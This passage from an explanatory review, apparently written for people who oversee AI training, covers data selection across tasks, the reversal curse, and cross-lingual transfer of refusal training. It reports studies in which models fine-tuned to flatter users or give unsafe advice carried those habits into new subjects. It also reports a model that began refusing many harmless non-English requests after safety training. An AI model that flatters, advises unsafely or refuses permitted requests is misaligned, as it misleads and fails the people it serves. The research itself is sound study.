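Of the 14 asymmetric pairs on Qwen3-32B, the six between tasks with written answers are better evidence that direction matters than the other eight. The four written tasks form six pairs, and all six are asymmetric, by 1.6 to 8.2 points. Each of the other eight includes a task with a fixed answer format, and in five of them the difference is under one point. The remaining three pair causal explanations with multiple choice or matching, tasks where no source moved the score by more than 0.7 points relative to an average source, so limited headroom may explain their asymmetry.

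### Why "more tasks help" does not mean adding every task

Developers often train on every task they have, because accuracy on an unseen task tends to rise with the number of training tasks. Siboni and Rostami prove that this trend can't justify adding every task. Suppose breadth itself is worth γ points per source, so that a mixture of d sources gains an extra γd. Since d is just the sum of the z_S, for any number c,

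Σ (β_S + c) × z_S + (γ − c) × d = Σ β_S × z_S + γ × d.

Adding a constant c to every source's effect and subtracting c from the value of breadth leaves all the predictions unchanged, so no amount of such data can separate the two.

Suppose, for example, that three sources change accuracy by +4, +1 and −2 points, and that breadth adds nothing. The results would be the same if the sources were worth +3, 0 and −3 points and each also added one point for breadth. In both cases, the first two sources together give +5 and all three give +3. Yet the average result rises with the number of sources, from +1 for one to +2 for two and +3 for three. Someone who looked only at that average would add the third source to the first two and lose two points.

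The trend measures the effect of the average source, weighted by how the experiment varies the mixtures. In the real data, the slope of accuracy against the number of sources had a correlation of 0.90 with the average source effect over 12 combinations of target and setting. Going from one source to six raised Qwen3-32B's average accuracy on causal explanations from 21.3% to 36.4%, but lowered it on definitions from 32.0% to 29.0%. Breadth may still have some value of its own, but an overseer doesn't need to know whether it does, because the choice depends on the total effect of adding each source, which the data do identify.

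### Choosing sources for one target

The selection rule is to keep only sources whose β for the target is positive before centring. For multi-hop questions on Qwen3-32B, this keeps definitions, causal explanations, matching and blank-filling, and drops critiques and both kinds of multiple choice. Before training on this mixture, Siboni and Rostami recorded a prediction that it would score 9.92 points higher than the uniform mixture, an equal split of all seven other tasks. The actual gain over three seeds was 11.89 points, with accuracy of 34% for the selected mixture and 22% for the uniform one.

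They made nine such predictions. One tested nothing because the rule kept every source. The other eight were off by 2.31 points on average, compared with 6.20 for a forecast of no change and more than 9 for a forecast based on the number of sources. Six of the eight selected mixtures clearly beat the uniform mixture, and the other two did slightly worse, by amounts within the noise.

For multi-hop questions and critiques, at least three-quarters of the predicted gain came from dropping the interferer. In practice, the map may therefore be more useful for finding one bad source than for ranking the good ones. Selection also did not make the models good at these tasks. It doubled Qwen3-32B's accuracy on critiques, but only from 8% to 16%.

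The table compares the selected mixture with mixtures chosen in other ways, on the three reasoning targets (causal explanations, multi-hop questions and critiques) for both neuroscience models. A negative figure means the other method did better.

| Other way of choosing | Lead of the map's mixture, in points |
|---|---|
| Use every source equally | +1.21 to +17.23 |
| Keep the sources most similar to the target | −0.53 to +9.68 |
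| Train on each source alone and keep the best few | −0.34 to +2.73 |
| Use only the single best source | −2.37 to +2.11 |

Each comparison uses one run per mixture, so differences of a point or two mean little. The methods that trailed the map by large margins don't measure each source's effect on the target. Choosing by similarity did worst on multi-hop questions and critiques, where it trailed the map by 3.11 to 9.68 points.

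The simplest measured choice, using only the single best source, did about as well on the target as the map, but averaged 2.70 points lower than the map's mixture on other tasks. Keeping the best few sources also worked well, but in that comparison the map had already set how many to keep. With five sources instead of three, this method trailed by 8.42 points for Mistral-24B on multi-hop questions. An overseer with a very small budget could reasonably start with one run per source, and fit a full map only if the choice of mixture remains unclear.

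The full map also takes fairly little compute. Its 94 mixtures take about 85 GPU-hours on Qwen3-32B (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour), and a reduced probe of 24 runs takes about 22 GPU-hours. In a retrospective test on that model, mixtures chosen from 24 random runs beat the broadest available mixture by 4.83 points, compared with 5.03 for the full set. With only eight runs, the gain varied much more from one draw to the next.

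An overseer would probably spend more on labels than on computing. Siboni and Rostami had GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, write their examples, but a probe that includes single-source runs like theirs needs up to 6,000 examples of each candidate task. It also needs graded test answers for the target, even though it uses no training examples from the target. An overseer who can't judge the target therefore can't fit the map and has to use a stand-in.

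### Reusing a map on another model or corpus

A map would be more useful if an overseer could fit it once and reuse it. Siboni and Rostami trained four smaller models, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on the mixtures selected for Qwen3-32B. These mixtures beat the uniform one in 11 of 12 cases, and the average gain over all 12 was 4.44 points. Fitting a new map at each size raised the average gain to 6.53 points, so reusing the old map gave about two-thirds of that gain.

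Overseers would usually want to use cheap experiments on a small model to choose data for one expensive run on a large model. The maps at different sizes are similar enough to make this plausible, but these tests only reused the largest model's selections on smaller ones. Chen and colleagues did use a map from a model with 125 million parameters to choose data for one with 1.3 billion, though both models are tiny by current standards.

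The map did not transfer to the immunotherapy abstracts. For the reasoning targets, the same model's entries on the abstracts and on the neuroscience papers had a correlation of only 0.55, and mixtures chosen with the map did no better than the broadest one. The reason is unclear because the documents were shorter, the pools of training examples were much smaller, and the test had only about 180 questions per task. For causal explanations, the range for the selected mixture's effect was −9.84 to +7.94 points, too wide to be informative. Critiques were still the worst source for multi-hop questions, but a new corpus probably needs a new probe with a larger test set.

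### Weaknesses of the evidence

Every written answer is scored by its similarity to a reference answer from GPT-5-mini, and no human judged the quality. Answer format affects these scores. On Mistral-24B, the selected mixture appeared to raise accuracy on critiques by 8.56 points, but only 0.2% of its answers ran to more than one sentence, compared with 94.4% under the uniform mixture. Among single-sentence answers, the gain vanished. That check is weak because so few of the uniform mixture's answers were single sentences, but it still casts doubt on the gain. The two largest gains, both on multi-hop questions, were almost unchanged under the same check, at 11.44 and 13.22 points.

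With a fixed total, the effect of a source is also confounded with the amount of data it supplies. That amount is unlikely to explain the map's advantage over similarity-based selection, though. When Siboni and Rostami cut the similarity-based mixtures to three sources, these mixtures still trailed the map's by 3.41 to 9.68 points on multi-hop questions and critiques, despite having at least as many examples per source. The study has no runs that hold the amount of data from each source fixed, which would show how much of the map reflects that amount.

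The formula also leaves out the order of training, which can matter as much as the choice of sources. Siboni and Rostami trained Qwen3-4B on definitions and critiques in two blocks. Multi-hop accuracy was 9.55 points higher with definitions last than with critiques last, on the same examples. They had predicted that putting the more helpful source last would generally help, but this held for only one of the five pairs of sources in the main test, and the opposite was clearly true for another. An overseer should therefore shuffle the sources in the same way in every run. Otherwise, an effect of order may be mistaken for transfer.

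Mixtures selected for one target scored an average of 2.40 points lower than the uniform mixture on other tasks. This matters to an overseer with several targets to cover.

### Unsafe advice and flattery

All eight tasks are questions about research papers, and none tests safe behaviour. Skill at answering such questions may generalize quite differently from a habit such as flattering users or giving dangerous advice.

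Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, studied habits of this kind. They fine-tuned five models on unsafe or flattering answers in one subject, such as medicine, and measured how often the models behaved the same way in other subjects. They converted each rate p to Φ⁻¹(p), the point on a standard normal curve with a share p of the area below it. On this scale, the two rates fell close to a straight line:

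Φ⁻¹(rate in new subject) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate in training subject).

Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved models along the line for a given pair of subjects, without changing its slope.

This adds a check to the basic procedure, because the two directions can appear to differ only because training on one source produced the habit more strongly. Suppose the same line, with α = −0.5 and β = 0.8, describes transfer in both directions. If training on A produces the habit in 84% of answers about A, the rate for B is 62%. If training on B produces it in only 50% of answers about B, the rate for A is 31%. The 31-point gap would disappear if training produced the habit at the same rate in both sources.

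Some asymmetry may remain after this correction. In one model, OLMo-3-7B, the slope for unsafe advice was 0.82 from medicine to extreme sports but only 0.16 from extreme sports to medicine. The 0.16 was unusually low, since the other four models had slopes of 0.39 to 0.66 from extreme sports to medicine. Flattery spread to new subjects about as strongly as it took hold in the training subject, which leaves little asymmetry for an overseer to exploit. These experiments all train models into bad habits, and training that removes bad habits may not spread in the same way.

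## Choosing the order in which facts and rules are stated

Transfer can fail even between two statements of the same fact. A model fine-tuned on "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*" can often produce the title when given Barrington's name, but not her name when given the title. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) named this failure. An overseer who writes facts or rules for training therefore has to decide which half of each sentence to put first, or whether to state everything in both orders.

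### The 2023 experiments

Berglund and colleagues invented people, each with a unique description, who could not have appeared in any model's pretraining data. They stated 30 facts only with the name first and 30 only with the description first, using 30 paraphrases of each fact. They stated another 30 facts in both orders, in separate documents, to give the model examples of facts that can be reversed. The table gives the largest GPT-3 model's percentage accuracy on questions with new wording.

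| Order in training | Asked for the description, given the name | Asked for the name, given the description |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description first | 0.1 | 96.7 |

The usual summary, that training on "A is B" does not teach "B is A", can sound like one-way transfer. But each order failed to give the other, so there is almost no directional asymmetry in these results. They fit the pattern in which neither source helps the other, and the remedy is to train on both orders. (The gap between 50.0 and 96.7 arises partly because a name is easier to match exactly than a description.)

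When given a description, models of all four sizes rated the correct name no more likely than a random one. A larger dataset of 40,000 documents did not help, and neither did including 30 facts stated both ways, although these made up half of the training documents. Far more two-way facts also failed to help in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026), where a small model trained from scratch on 19,800 facts in both directions and 200 in only one still scored near zero on the missing reversals. An overseer probably can't teach a model to reverse facts by giving it a sample of reversed ones, and so has to state both ways every fact that the model will need in reverse.

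A second experiment, which asked about real people, looks more like one-way recall. In 2023 GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. These figures are not directly comparable, because Berglund and colleagues asked the second question only about the 1,573 pairs for which GPT-4 had already named the parent. They suspect that the training text contained fewer sentences in which the parent came first. If so, the asymmetry came from the data, and the experiment is little evidence about whether models learn better from one order than the other.

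### How newer models do

Newer models still fail to reverse facts they learned in one order through fine-tuning. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, repeated the fictitious-people experiment with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model had to rank the right name above three wrong ones. Guessing would have given 25%, but it scored near zero because it always ranked names that had followed a description in training highest, whatever the question. Reversing only some of the facts could therefore make a model worse on the rest. In 2026, Coda-Forno and colleagues also found near-zero accuracy for Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google.

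Newer models do much better on well-known facts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if the model could complete it in its original context, and as known only if the model could also answer two questions in each direction. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts and failed to recall 25–33% without reasoning first, so they knew more than 60% in both directions. But a fact on Wikipedia probably appears elsewhere on the web in the other order, so this result doesn't show that newer models have learned to reverse facts.

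Reverse questions were still harder than direct ones when the model had to produce the answer, but not in multiple choice. Reasoning before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had stored but could not state directly, and it helped most with rare facts and reverse questions. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models mostly have the information but fail to retrieve it. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) suggests one reason that reasoning helps. On simple questions, models often write down related facts first, which may make the answer easier to retrieve.

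### When the question contains both items

Multiple-choice tests also show an asymmetry that depends on direction. In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned six open models on the same fictitious people and added questions with four options. The scores below are percentages for Llama 3 8B, and guessing on multiple choice would give 25. The open-question scores measure how much of the correct wording the answer contained.

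| Order in training | Open question, name given | Open question, description given | Multiple choice, name given | Multiple choice, description given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | 94.4 | 2.7 | 71.8 | 78.3 |
| Description first | 4.9 | 86.1 | 28.1 | 31.4 |

On open questions, models trained in either order failed, as usual, when the question reversed that order. On multiple-choice questions, name-first training worked in both directions in all six models, with scores of 65–78%, while description-first training worked in neither, with scores of 22–31%. Oddly, a model trained with the description first could usually produce the right name unaided but could not pick it from a list.

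Lin and colleagues attribute this to models starting their recall from names. When asked to write down the most relevant fact before choosing, the models began with a name at least 70% of the time, even if the question gave a description. After name-first training, a model can recall the description that goes with each name among the options and check for a match. After description-first training, it can't reliably recall descriptions from names. For example, one model had learned that the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" was Uriah Hawthorne, but it "recalled" that the composer was Xavier Pendleton, another of the options, and chose him.

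Extending training from 3 to 20 passes over the data did not help. Adding practice questions about other people improved only the answers about those people. The finding seems solid for biographies, and a second dataset about books and their stories gave a similar result. But nobody has established why recall starts from names. An overseer who can use only one order should put the name first if later questions will show both items. It is less clear which part of a rule, if any, works like a name.

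### Why training in one order leaves the other untouched

If *a* always comes before *b* in the training text, next-word prediction raises p(b | a), the probability of *b* given *a*, and nothing directly trains p(a | b). The two are mathematically linked, because the probability of the pair can be factorized in either order:

p(a, b) = p(a) · p(b | a) = p(b) · p(a | b).

This is the basis of what some researchers call the "factorization curse". A model that had learned p(a) and p(b | a) perfectly would have enough information to answer the reverse question, but it would have to try every possible *a* to see which best predicted *b*. Ordinary training doesn't make it do that search. Having only four options shortens the search, which may be why name-first training is enough for multiple choice.

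The same thing is visible in the weights of a very small model. Let W[y, x] be the score the model gives to the next word y after the word x, and train it on "Alice → Bob", meaning that Alice's husband is Bob. The gradients of the loss, −log p(Bob | Alice), are

for W[Bob, Alice]: p(Bob | Alice) − 1

for W[Alice, Bob]: 0.

Training increases the weight from Alice to Bob but doesn't change the weight from Bob to Alice, because Bob was never the input. A weight in the earlier example of counting faults in summaries stayed at zero for the same reason.

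Zhu and colleagues (2024) analyzed how a one-layer transformer, a minimal version of the network behind modern language models, changes during training and found the same failure. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) extend the analysis to a network whose weights are the product of two matrices, so that learning one association can affect another. They prove that forward training still gives every candidate name the same score on the reverse question.

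They also prove that adding statements with no information in them, such as "The name of Alice is Alice", can fix this. A stripped-down case with one couple gives the idea. Training in this kind of network favors weights with a small nuclear norm, which is the sum of a matrix's singular values and is low when the rows resemble one another. Let x be the weight from Bob to Alice:

| Training data | Weights out of Alice (to Alice, to Bob) | Weights out of Bob (to Alice, to Bob) | Nuclear norm | Lowest at |
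|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward fact only | 0, 1 | x, 0 | 1 + \|x\| | x = 0 |
| Forward fact and both identities | 1, 1 | x, 1 | √(3 + x² + 2\|1 − x\|) | x = 1 |

With the identity statements, the simplest solution fills in the reverse weight, although no training example required it. In a pretrained model with 1 billion parameters, the method raised success on reversal tasks from near zero to as much as 50%. The proof assumes that the model represents "husband" and "wife" as exact opposites, which real models may do only roughly. Still, the result suggests that the reversal curse depends partly on which solution training favors and isn't an absolute limit of next-word prediction.

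### What fixes it

Berglund and colleagues found that paraphrases that keep the order of a fact don't help a model generalize in the other direction. *Enhancing LLM Knowledge Learning through Generalization* (2025) reports that only reversing part or all of the training text helps. The simplest remedy is therefore to train on each fact in both orders.

Another remedy changes what the model has to predict. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared two training methods on GLM, which supports both. The 2-billion-parameter version scored 0% in reverse when trained with next-word prediction and 88% when trained to fill in blanks using the words on both sides. The 10-billion version went from 0% to 74%. This is good evidence that the training objective matters, because the model and the facts were the same. They also adapted Llama to train by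 filling in blanks, which raised its score by about 70 points.

Coda-Forno and colleagues tested what makes such methods work. In one method, the model reads a copy of the sentence with some words masked and then predicts the full sentence. Gemma 3 4B reached 45.0% accuracy on reversed facts about fictitious people and 16.7% on reversed comparisons between nonsense words. When the first item in the fact was never masked, accuracy fell to 0% on both. The method seems to work because masking the first item trains the model to predict it from the rest of the fact, which is the reverse direction. The model's internal representations of a fact and its reverse stayed far apart, and a simple classifier could not distinguish the step between them from the step to an unrelated fact. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the model stores the fact and its reverse as two separate entries, though they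 could not rule out a more complicated link.

*Exploring the Reversal Curse and Other Deductive Logical Reasoning* (Wu, Yang and Wang, 2023) reports about 99% accuracy in reverse for BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions. This is weaker evidence because BERT only had to classify statements as right or wrong, which tests recognition, and recognition is often easier than recall.

Most overseers can change their data more easily than their training objective, and they can use a language model to rewrite it. Lampinen and colleagues prompted a model to rephrase and reverse each training sentence. They also gave it the whole dataset and asked what followed from each document. Fine-tuning on the original data plus these inferences raised accuracy on questions about the fictitious people from near zero to almost the maximum. It also improved other inferences, such as chaining two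 facts together. Fine-tuning on the original data alone produced some correct reversals when the facts belonged to a larger body of connected knowledge. For instance, a model that has learned that eagles have wings may guess that they are birds. This help is unreliable because it depends on what else is in the data.

### Why the prompt works better

Models easily reverse a fact when it is in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues put each statement in GPT-3's prompt, along with three worked examples, and asked the model to reverse it. Even the smallest version, with 350 million parameters, scored at least 96%. Gemini 1.5 Flash did nearly as well with the entire training set in its prompt, although its accuracy was near zero after fine-tuning on the same facts.

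*Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) uses the sentence "Plato taught Aristotle" to illustrate the difference between reading a fact in the prompt and learning it in training. A model trained on the sentence can answer "Who did Plato teach?" with or without the sentence in its prompt. It can answer "Who taught Aristotle?" if the sentence is in the prompt, but generally not from training alone. With the sentence in the prompt, the model can find "Aristotle" and copy the name "Plato" from beside it. Without the sentence, it needs a stored association from Aristotle to Plato, which training did not create.

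This suggests looking up the relevant document and putting it in the prompt. In tests with small models, doing so largely solved the reversal problem, but the researchers supplied the right document themselves, so the tests did not cover the difficulty of finding it. Without practice at using a fact and its reverse within one document, the models scored only about 12%. Unlike writing extra training data, looking up documents doesn't require anyone to guess in advance which questions will come up. A text search for "Aristotle" finds the sentence whichever name comes first.

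### Should models reverse what they read?

Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg (2025) object in *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* that natural-language sentences are rarely reversible. "A mental illness is the same as a physical illness" makes a different point from "A physical illness is the same as a mental illness", and "night and day" suggests a contrast, while "day and night" suggests something relentless. So a model trained on ordinary text might be right not to assume that a sentence holds in reverse.

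This is a good reason not to want a model that reverses everything. It explains the experiments less well, because each description in them applied to only one person, so the reversal was valid. The same models also accepted the reversal when the fact was in the prompt. Weissweiler and colleagues themselves allow that it may be reasonable to expect truly symmetric knowledge to be reversible. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that a fair test needs a proper inverse, such as "parent of" for "child of", and that merely swapping the two items may reward a false inference. The objection matters more for rules than for facts about individuals, since many situations can call for the same response.

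### A rule for holding payments

Suppose a bank fine-tunes an assistant on the rule "If a customer asks to send more than £5,000 to a new payee, hold the payment." The assistant will usually see the request first and then have to decide what to do, which is the order of the rule. If a member of staff later asks "When do you hold payments?", the assistant has to recall the request from the action, and it may fail to mention large transfers.

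The bank could add a reversed sentence, but "If you hold a payment, the customer is sending more than £5,000 to a new payee" is false if the bank also holds payments from stolen accounts. A correct version has to list every reason for a hold: "The assistant holds a payment if it is a large transfer to a new payee, or if the account may be stolen." Someone has to check the whole set of rules before reversing any of them. A language model that reverses one sentence at a time would miss the other reasons.

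If the bank can include only one order, it should put the situation first. Berglund and colleagues tested a close analogue in their third experiment. They trained Llama models on instructions either in the form "Answer *question* with *answer*" or in the form "Answer with *answer* when you see *question*", along with 1,000 worked examples, and then asked held-out questions. Accuracy was above 80% when the instruction put the question first and below 7% when it put the answer first. These were 2023 models and the instructions were fairly arbitrary, so a model would probably do better with a sensible rule that it could partly guess. But people often write rules with the action first ("Hold the payment if..."), which is the wrong order for training a model to act on them.

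| Use of the rule | What the model is given | Order to train on |
|---|---|---|
| Handling a request | S | S first |
| Explaining when it holds payments | R | R first, with every cause listed |
| Judging a transcript | S and R | uncertain, so test both |
| Following a rule in the prompt | the rule and S | either |

Much oversight data doesn't depend on recall in reverse. A demonstration shows a request and then a good response, the same order in which the model will later receive requests and respond. A reward model is given the request and the response together. It can still have trouble if it has to recall a grading rule from fine-tuning, since the multiple-choice results show that being given both items is not always enough. Putting the rule in its prompt avoids the problem.

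The order matters most when an overseer trains a model on written facts or policies, including documents about principles, and then relies on the model to use them in the reverse order. It can also mislead an auditor. A model trained on "Hold the payment if..." could explain the policy correctly when asked about it, but still send the money when a customer makes a request that the policy covers. An auditor should therefore test the model with such requests as well as questions about the rule.

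## Choosing the languages of the training data

Overseers often label in English because it has the most graders and existing data. This choice relies on the common belief that training in a high-resource language, one with plenty of text for models to learn from, improves low-resource languages, while training in a low-resource language does little for any other. Recent experiments only partly support this belief. Some low-resource languages do gain less than others from training in a different language, but several improve other languages when models train in them.

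### Eleven languages as sources and targets

Dymkiewicz and colleagues ran the most balanced experiment. They used nine open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, and four multiple-choice tests in eleven languages. Each run fine-tuned one model on one test in one language, using at most 300 examples, and then scored the model on all 44 combinations of test and language.

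Training on a test in one language raised scores on the same test in other languages by 1.25 points on average, about 62% of the gain from training in the target language. Scores fell by at least one point more often when only the test changed (11.4% of cases) than when only the language changed (7.1%), and they did so in 9.5% of cases when both changed. On this evidence, an overseer who cannot label everything would do better to leave out a language than a task.

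A language's donor score is the average gain it gives the other ten, and its recipient score is the average gain it gets from them.

| Family or language | Donor score | Recipient score |
|---|---|---|
| Germanic (English, German) | 1.40 | 1.38 |
| Romance (Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, French) | 1.35 | 1.52 |
| Indonesian | 1.33 | 1.11 |
| Chinese | 1.25 | 1.19 |
| Arabic | 0.99 | 1.14 |
| Indic (Hindi, Bengali) | 0.97 | 0.72 |

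Hindi and Bengali are the weakest donors as well as the weakest recipients, but they lag much further as recipients. Bengali's donor score is 63% of the highest (English, at 1.53), while its recipient score of 0.60 is 28% of the highest (Spanish, at 2.13). In nine of Bengali's ten pairs, training in Bengali raised the other language's scores more than training in that language raised Bengali's. For example, training in Bengali raised German scores by 1.28 points, while training in German raised Bengali scores by 0.56. The exception was English, which raised Bengali scores by 0.91 points when used for training, while training in Bengali raised English scores by 0.71.

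Weak transfer is therefore often due to the target language, which accounted for 75% of the variation in these effects, while the source language accounted for only 9%. Labeling only English would use the best single source, but even English does not help Bengali much. Switching to another source would not solve the problem, because English is already the best one for Bengali, ahead of Chinese (0.72) and Hindi (0.67).

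However, these scores mostly reflect one test. Training on TruthfulQA raised scores in other languages by 3.91 points, compared with an average of about 0.4 for the other three tests. The ranking of recipients by how much they gain from a given donor was also almost unrelated across models, with a median rank correlation of 0.03, so only the broad tiers are reliable. Bengali had the smallest gains and the lowest rate of harm. Its scores barely moved, perhaps because small models are too weak in Bengali for 300 examples to make much difference.

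### Is English the best source?

By 2022, researchers were describing languages as donors and recipients. In *A Balanced Data Approach for Evaluating Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Malkin, Limisiewicz and Stanovsky (2022) pretrained BERT-type models on equal amounts of text in each language. They found that the choice of pretraining languages affected performance in languages the models had not been trained on for the task.

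The results for English are less favourable in reinforcement learning. In *GRPO Beyond English*, Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) trained nine models of up to 8 billion parameters, separately in each of eleven languages, on reasoning puzzles that a program can generate and check. They rewarded correct answers and, in the runs described here, reasoning in English. The table gives the average gains across the models, in percentage points, on new puzzles of the same types.

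| Language | Gain from training in it | Gain from training in English | Gain it gives English |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 26.4 | 22.9 | 23.8 |
| French | 25.6 | 21.8 | 23.0 |
| Bengali | 30.7 | 22.7 | 21.9 |
| Telugu | 31.2 | 18.9 | 20.8 |
| Swahili | 32.2 | 17.3 | 20.4 |

Training on Swahili or Telugu improved English more than training on English improved either of them, contrary to the common belief. English training produced 87% of the gain that direct training produced in German, but only 54% in Swahili. It improved the other ten languages by an average of 21.2 points, ahead of only Swahili training. Spanish was the best training language, at 22.8 points. This may be because every run except the English one gave the model practice at reading a puzzle in another language and reasoning about it in English. However, the gaps between most training languages are small, and each run used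 a single seed.

Direct training had a much smaller advantage on types of puzzle that the models had not practised. On these puzzles, Swahili training raised Swahili scores by 7.4 points and English training raised them by 5.9. Much of the benefit of direct training may therefore be specific to the tasks the models trained on.

Leaving English out of the training data made many models worse at hard maths problems across many languages. Training in English mostly prevented this loss, and a mixture of all eleven languages prevented it less reliably. Some Qwen models trained only in Swahili or Telugu also got much worse at unfamiliar puzzles with English content, although they kept their performance in the training language. An overseer who trains on a low-resource language should probably keep some English in the mixture and test for such losses.

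### Refusal training in one language

English does much better as a source of safety training. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) collected harmful requests in twelve European languages, each paired with a refusal and an unsafe answer. They took versions of Llama 3.1 that other developers had altered to stop them refusing, and trained them with direct preference optimization, which teaches a model to favour the better answer in each pair without a reward model. The unsafe rate below is the share of harmful requests that a model answers unsafely.

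The 8-billion-parameter model was trained on one language at a time. Before training, its unsafe rate was 54% in Latvian and 75% in English. Training in English lowered the Latvian rate to 6%, a drop of 48 points, or 89% of the starting rate. Training in Latvian lowered the English rate to 35%, a drop of 40 points, or 53%. The gap between the final rates is weaker support for the common belief than it looks, because the English rate started higher. English training transferred better on either measure, but the size of its advantage depends on how one adjusts for the starting rates.

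Training in English even worked better than training in the target language for seven of the other eleven languages. In Latvian, for example, the unsafe rate was 6.2% after English training and 8.1% after Latvian training. The models had been able to refuse before developers removed the ability, so this may be another case of elicitation. English training might work less well for teaching a behaviour the models never had. Language models also wrote the training examples, and they may have written better English than Latvian.

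Training on a related language helped, but training on English helped more. In Polish, the unsafe rate was 3.9% after training on Czech, 3.4% after training on Polish itself, and 2.0% after training on English. In Latvian, the rate was 13.8% after training on Lithuanian, its closest relative in the set. That was lower than after training on most other languages, but higher than after training on English or French.

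The advantage of English did not hold in the 70-billion-parameter model. The table gives average unsafe rates, in percent, for the six lower-resource languages.

| Training data | Examples | 8B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 2,889 | 3.3 | 9.1 |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 3.9 | 5.2 |
| All except English | 31,779 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| All twelve languages | 34,668 | 6.0 | 0.8 |

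Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that training on English alone is not enough, and the larger model's results support this. Its unsafe rate in Slovenian was 19.8% after English-only training and 1.5% after training on all twelve languages. But the twelve-language set has twelve times as many examples, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from the added languages rather than the extra data. A fairer test would divide 2,889 examples, the size of the English-only set, among the twelve languages.

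The small model did well after English-only training, but it often answered in the wrong language. The share of answers in the user's language fell by nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. An English refusal of a Slovak request counts as safe but is of little use to someone who can't read English.

### Languages left out of training

Leaving some languages out of a broad training set tests whether an overseer needs labels in every language. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) fine-tuned models on harmful and harmless requests in 44 languages, then tested them in those languages and 16 others. The table gives unsafe rates on translated requests, excluding English.

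| Model | Trained languages, before → after | Left-out languages, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.2% → 1.1% | 11.0% → 2.3% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 24.3% → 2.8% | 15.1% → 3.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0% → 2.0% | 16.0% → 2.1% |

Safer behaviour clearly spread to languages left out of the training set. However, the set included close relatives of several of these languages, such as Spanish for Catalan and Croatian for Bosnian, so the result does not support training in English alone.

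Some left-out languages also benefited less than the average. In Apertus, an open Swiss model, the unsafe rate fell only from 12.4% to 9.7% in Zulu and from 11.1% to 6.9% in Hausa, while the other 14 left-out languages ended at an average of 1.4%. Training directly on a language did not always help either. Olmo's unsafe rate in Amharic rose from 5.8% to 23.1%, even though the training set included Amharic.

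A model can also become safer by refusing too much. After training, Olmo refused 19.8% of harmless requests in languages other than English, up from 2.7%. Its English rate hardly changed, from 10.3% to 10.1%, so an overseer who tested only in English would have missed the problem. The true increase may be smaller, because human reviewers agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked. Apertus refused fewer harmless requests after the same kind of training, and Llama's rate rose by less than a percentage point.

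Even fine-tuning on harmless data can alter a model's safety. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that the effect depends on the model and the language of the data, and recommends testing in several languages.

### Why refusals may not carry over

*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 studies, most of which attribute poor transfer to uneven coverage of languages in pretraining. On this explanation, if a model represents a language only weakly, safety training in English has little effect on its behavior in that language.

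However, understanding a language is not always enough. In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that correctly answers a general-knowledge question in a language but fails to refuse a harmful request in it. They suggest that the request does not reliably reach the parts of the model that produce refusals.

*Who Transfers Safety?* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) provides some causal evidence for shared parts of this kind. It looked for neurons that matter for harmful requests but not for ordinary ones, and found that English and other languages share a small set of them. Disabling the shared neurons in Qwen3-8B raised its average unsafe rate outside English from 18.1% to 27.6%, while disabling the same number of random neurons raised it only to 18.4%. Languages that shared more of these neurons with English also tended to be safer.

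Miao and colleagues extended the idea to connections between neurons in successive layers. Disrupting the connections shared with English raised the same model's unsafe rate from 32.5% to 91.7%. Disrupting the full set for each language, which includes the shared ones, raised it only to 82.7%. If each connection simply added some safety, disrupting the full set should have raised the rate more, so the account is probably incomplete. Still, both studies give a plausible reason for weak recipients: the model can refuse, but requests in some languages don't trigger the refusal. Both groups then trained only the relevant parts of the model on matching English and target-language examples. This remedy still needs data in the target language, although machine translation can supply it.

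Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, measured how much of the English signal survives in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. For each language they subtracted a model's average internal state on safe prompts from its average on harmful ones. If r_en is this difference for English and r_L is the difference for another language, the retained share is

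100 × (r_L · r_en) / (r_en · r_en).

A retained share of 100% would mean that harmful prompts in another language move the model as far along the English direction as harmful prompts in English do. The share was below 10%, and often negative, in 11 of 12 model-language pairs. The exception was Swahili in a Llama model, at 27%.

This measure may not predict behaviour well, because a model could refuse through something other than the English direction. Oppong and colleagues analysed the models' internal states, not their answers. In the tests by Neuwinger and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B had an unsafe rate of 16.8% in Swahili and 8.7% in Hausa before further training, even though Hausa's retained share in the Llama model was slightly negative. The two groups used different prompts and possibly different versions of Llama, but an overseer should still check actual answers before concluding that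 a language is unprotected.

### Harms that translation misses

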